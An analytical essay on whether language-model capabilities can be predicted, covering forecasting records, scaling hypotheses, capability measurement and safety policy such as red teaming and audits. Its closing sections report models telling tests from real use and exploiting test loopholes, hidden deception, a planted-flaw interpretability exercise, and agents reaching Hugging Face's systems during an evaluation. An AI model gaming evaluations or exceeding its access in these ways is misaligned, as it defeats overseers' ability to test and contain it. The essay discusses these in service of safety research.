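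Researchers can explain only some of the failures to predict capabilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* compares neural networks to chaotic systems such as the weather, and cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as replacing every weight with a new random one. This sensitivity helps explain why two models of the same size give different answers to individual questions, but not why an ability appears at one scale rather than another. Experiments with many random seeds have shown that chance matters near the threshold, but practically all large models today can add three-digit numbers, whatever their starting weights. The scale at which an ability appears is therefore hard to predict more because researchers lack knowledge of a fairly stable property than because training is chaotic.

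The direction of past errors also suggests that forecasters were missing something. Bowman describes a 2021 competition in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that language models would achieve on two tasks over the next four years. They had access to experts and a financial incentive to be accurate, but results after one year were well above their consensus forecast for 2024. Forecasters who understand a random process should sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low. But two tasks are a small sample, and the best score also depends on how much companies spend and which new methods they invent, which the forecasters could have misjudged.

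Some capability forecasts have a tested margin of error, such as those Hu and colleagues made partway through training runs. But no one has a comparable record for predicting new abilities before training. A forecaster needs about 84 independent cases to check, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, whether events forecast at 70% happen about 70% of the time. A weather service can collect that many forecasts in a few months. A developer could make 84 predictions about a single large model, but they would not be independent, because if the model turned out better than expected overall, most of them would probably be wrong in the same direction.

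With the repaired premise, the argument supports the conclusion that developers understand models' capabilities less well than meteorologists understand the weather, but not that developers understand nothing about those capabilities.

### Weak and strong scaling hypotheses

The argument also assumes that researchers can tell when a capability has appeared. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) questions this assumption as part of a wider criticism of claims about scale. It distinguishes a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss on unseen data falls as a power law in compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

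They argue that an experiment could refute the weak hypothesis, since the loss might stop falling. This is broadly right, but the usual equation includes a floor for the loss, so the curve should eventually flatten. The loss would have to flatten well above that floor to count against the hypothesis. They consider the weak hypothesis uninteresting on its own, because people care about loss mainly for its supposed connection with abilities.

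The strong hypothesis is more interesting, but they think no experiment could refute it. It doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when, so if the next model shows nothing new, a supporter can say that a new ability will appear in the model after that. Some researchers also define an emergent ability as one that appears unpredictably. "Nobody can predict emergent abilities" is then true by definition, and we learn nothing about the models from it.

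The first premise can avoid this problem if it specifies a task and a method. For example, someone might claim that no method applied to GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion parameters could have predicted 80% accuracy on three-digit addition at 175 billion. A researcher could refute this by producing such a method, though a real test would have to use a jump that nobody has seen yet. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that researchers register their predictions in advance and use several kinds of metric, partly because of the dispute over whether scoring rules create the jumps.

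Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also object to how models' abilities are measured. Psychologists trust intelligence tests partly because people who do well on one tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests measure something in common. Commentators have given GPT-4 an IQ score of 150 and Claude 3 a score of 100, but Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider these scores meaningless because the models' results don't show the same pattern of correlations. They make a similar point about tests of whether apes understand what others know or want. Researchers have a reason to expect these tests to measure that ability in apes, who need it to cooperate and compete, but there is no such account for a language model.

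Ruan and colleagues' results count somewhat against this objection. A single general score captured most of the differences between the models they studied, so tests of language models do correlate strongly with one another. But this common factor might only reflect how much compute and good data each model received, and it needn't resemble human intelligence.

Anwar and colleagues agree that researchers lack a rigorous concept of capability. They add that benchmarks can't distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that can but doesn't. If a score jumps unexpectedly, the model may therefore have had the ability already, and the forecaster may have been right about the ability but wrong about the test score.

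This objection weakens the first premise but still suggests that developers' understanding is limited, since people who can't define what they are measuring don't understand it well. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin remark that things were hot or cold before anyone invented the thermometer, and machines may similarly be intelligent before anyone can measure their intelligence. But physicists needed thermometers to find the gas laws, and developers may need a sound measure of intelligence to find laws that predict it.

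The objection also matters less for practical tasks. We can tell whether an agent has broken into a server or a program has passed its tests without a theory of machine intelligence. Many of the abilities that worry people can be checked in this way, so we can tell whether a forecast of them was right.

### What the argument is used to justify

In response to this unpredictability, Ganguli and colleagues recommended that companies deliberately try to make their models misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and publish their methods. They also suggested paying outsiders who find reliable ways to break a model. They asked funders to support tools that search for unknown abilities, since a fixed set of questions only measures abilities that someone has already thought of. Finally, they called for research into how often jumps in ability occur and whether anything gives warning of them.

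Other proposals were for governments to support audits and the monitoring of released systems, and to give academics access to more computing power. A model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million to train, compared with $5 billion to build the Large Hadron Collider.

The case for testing a model before release requires only that forecasts are unreliable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance that a new model has an ability that would cause $100 million of damage if the developer released the model. If a test costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of catching the ability, it prevents an expected $1.6 million of damage. The test is therefore worth running even though the forecaster thinks the model probably lacks the ability. Engineers test new aircraft for the same reason, and this doesn't show that they don't understand flight.

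The stronger claim, that researchers don't understand how models work, matters to the argument that testing isn't enough. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Amodei compares looking for deception by questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists. Better forecasts of benchmark scores wouldn't solve this problem. Developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's answers, and they could look for it in the model's internal workings.

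Anwar and colleagues argue for understanding models by comparing them with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, which engineers could hardly make safe without knowing the physics. Medicine is a partial counterexample, because regulators sometimes approve drugs based on clinical trials when nobody knows exactly how the drugs work. But the comparison with medicine is much less reassuring if a model can detect that it is being tested, which a drug can't do.

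Even then, the claim that models are poorly understood justifies research on their internal workings more than relying on the results. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the tools would find a flaw that nobody had planted. Barez and colleagues say it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Amodei opposed requiring companies to use these methods because they were too undeveloped for a law to specify what companies should do. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices.

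Neither claim determines how strict the rules should be. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but they describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Choosing between these risks requires estimates of how likely and how severe the harms are, which a model's unpredictability doesn't provide.

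Unreliable forecasts mean that tests after training can come too late. OpenAI's agents gained access to Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, before any decision to release the agents. A developer who can't forecast what a model will be able to do therefore has to isolate it before testing begins and choose safeguards that would still work if the model were considerably more capable than expected.
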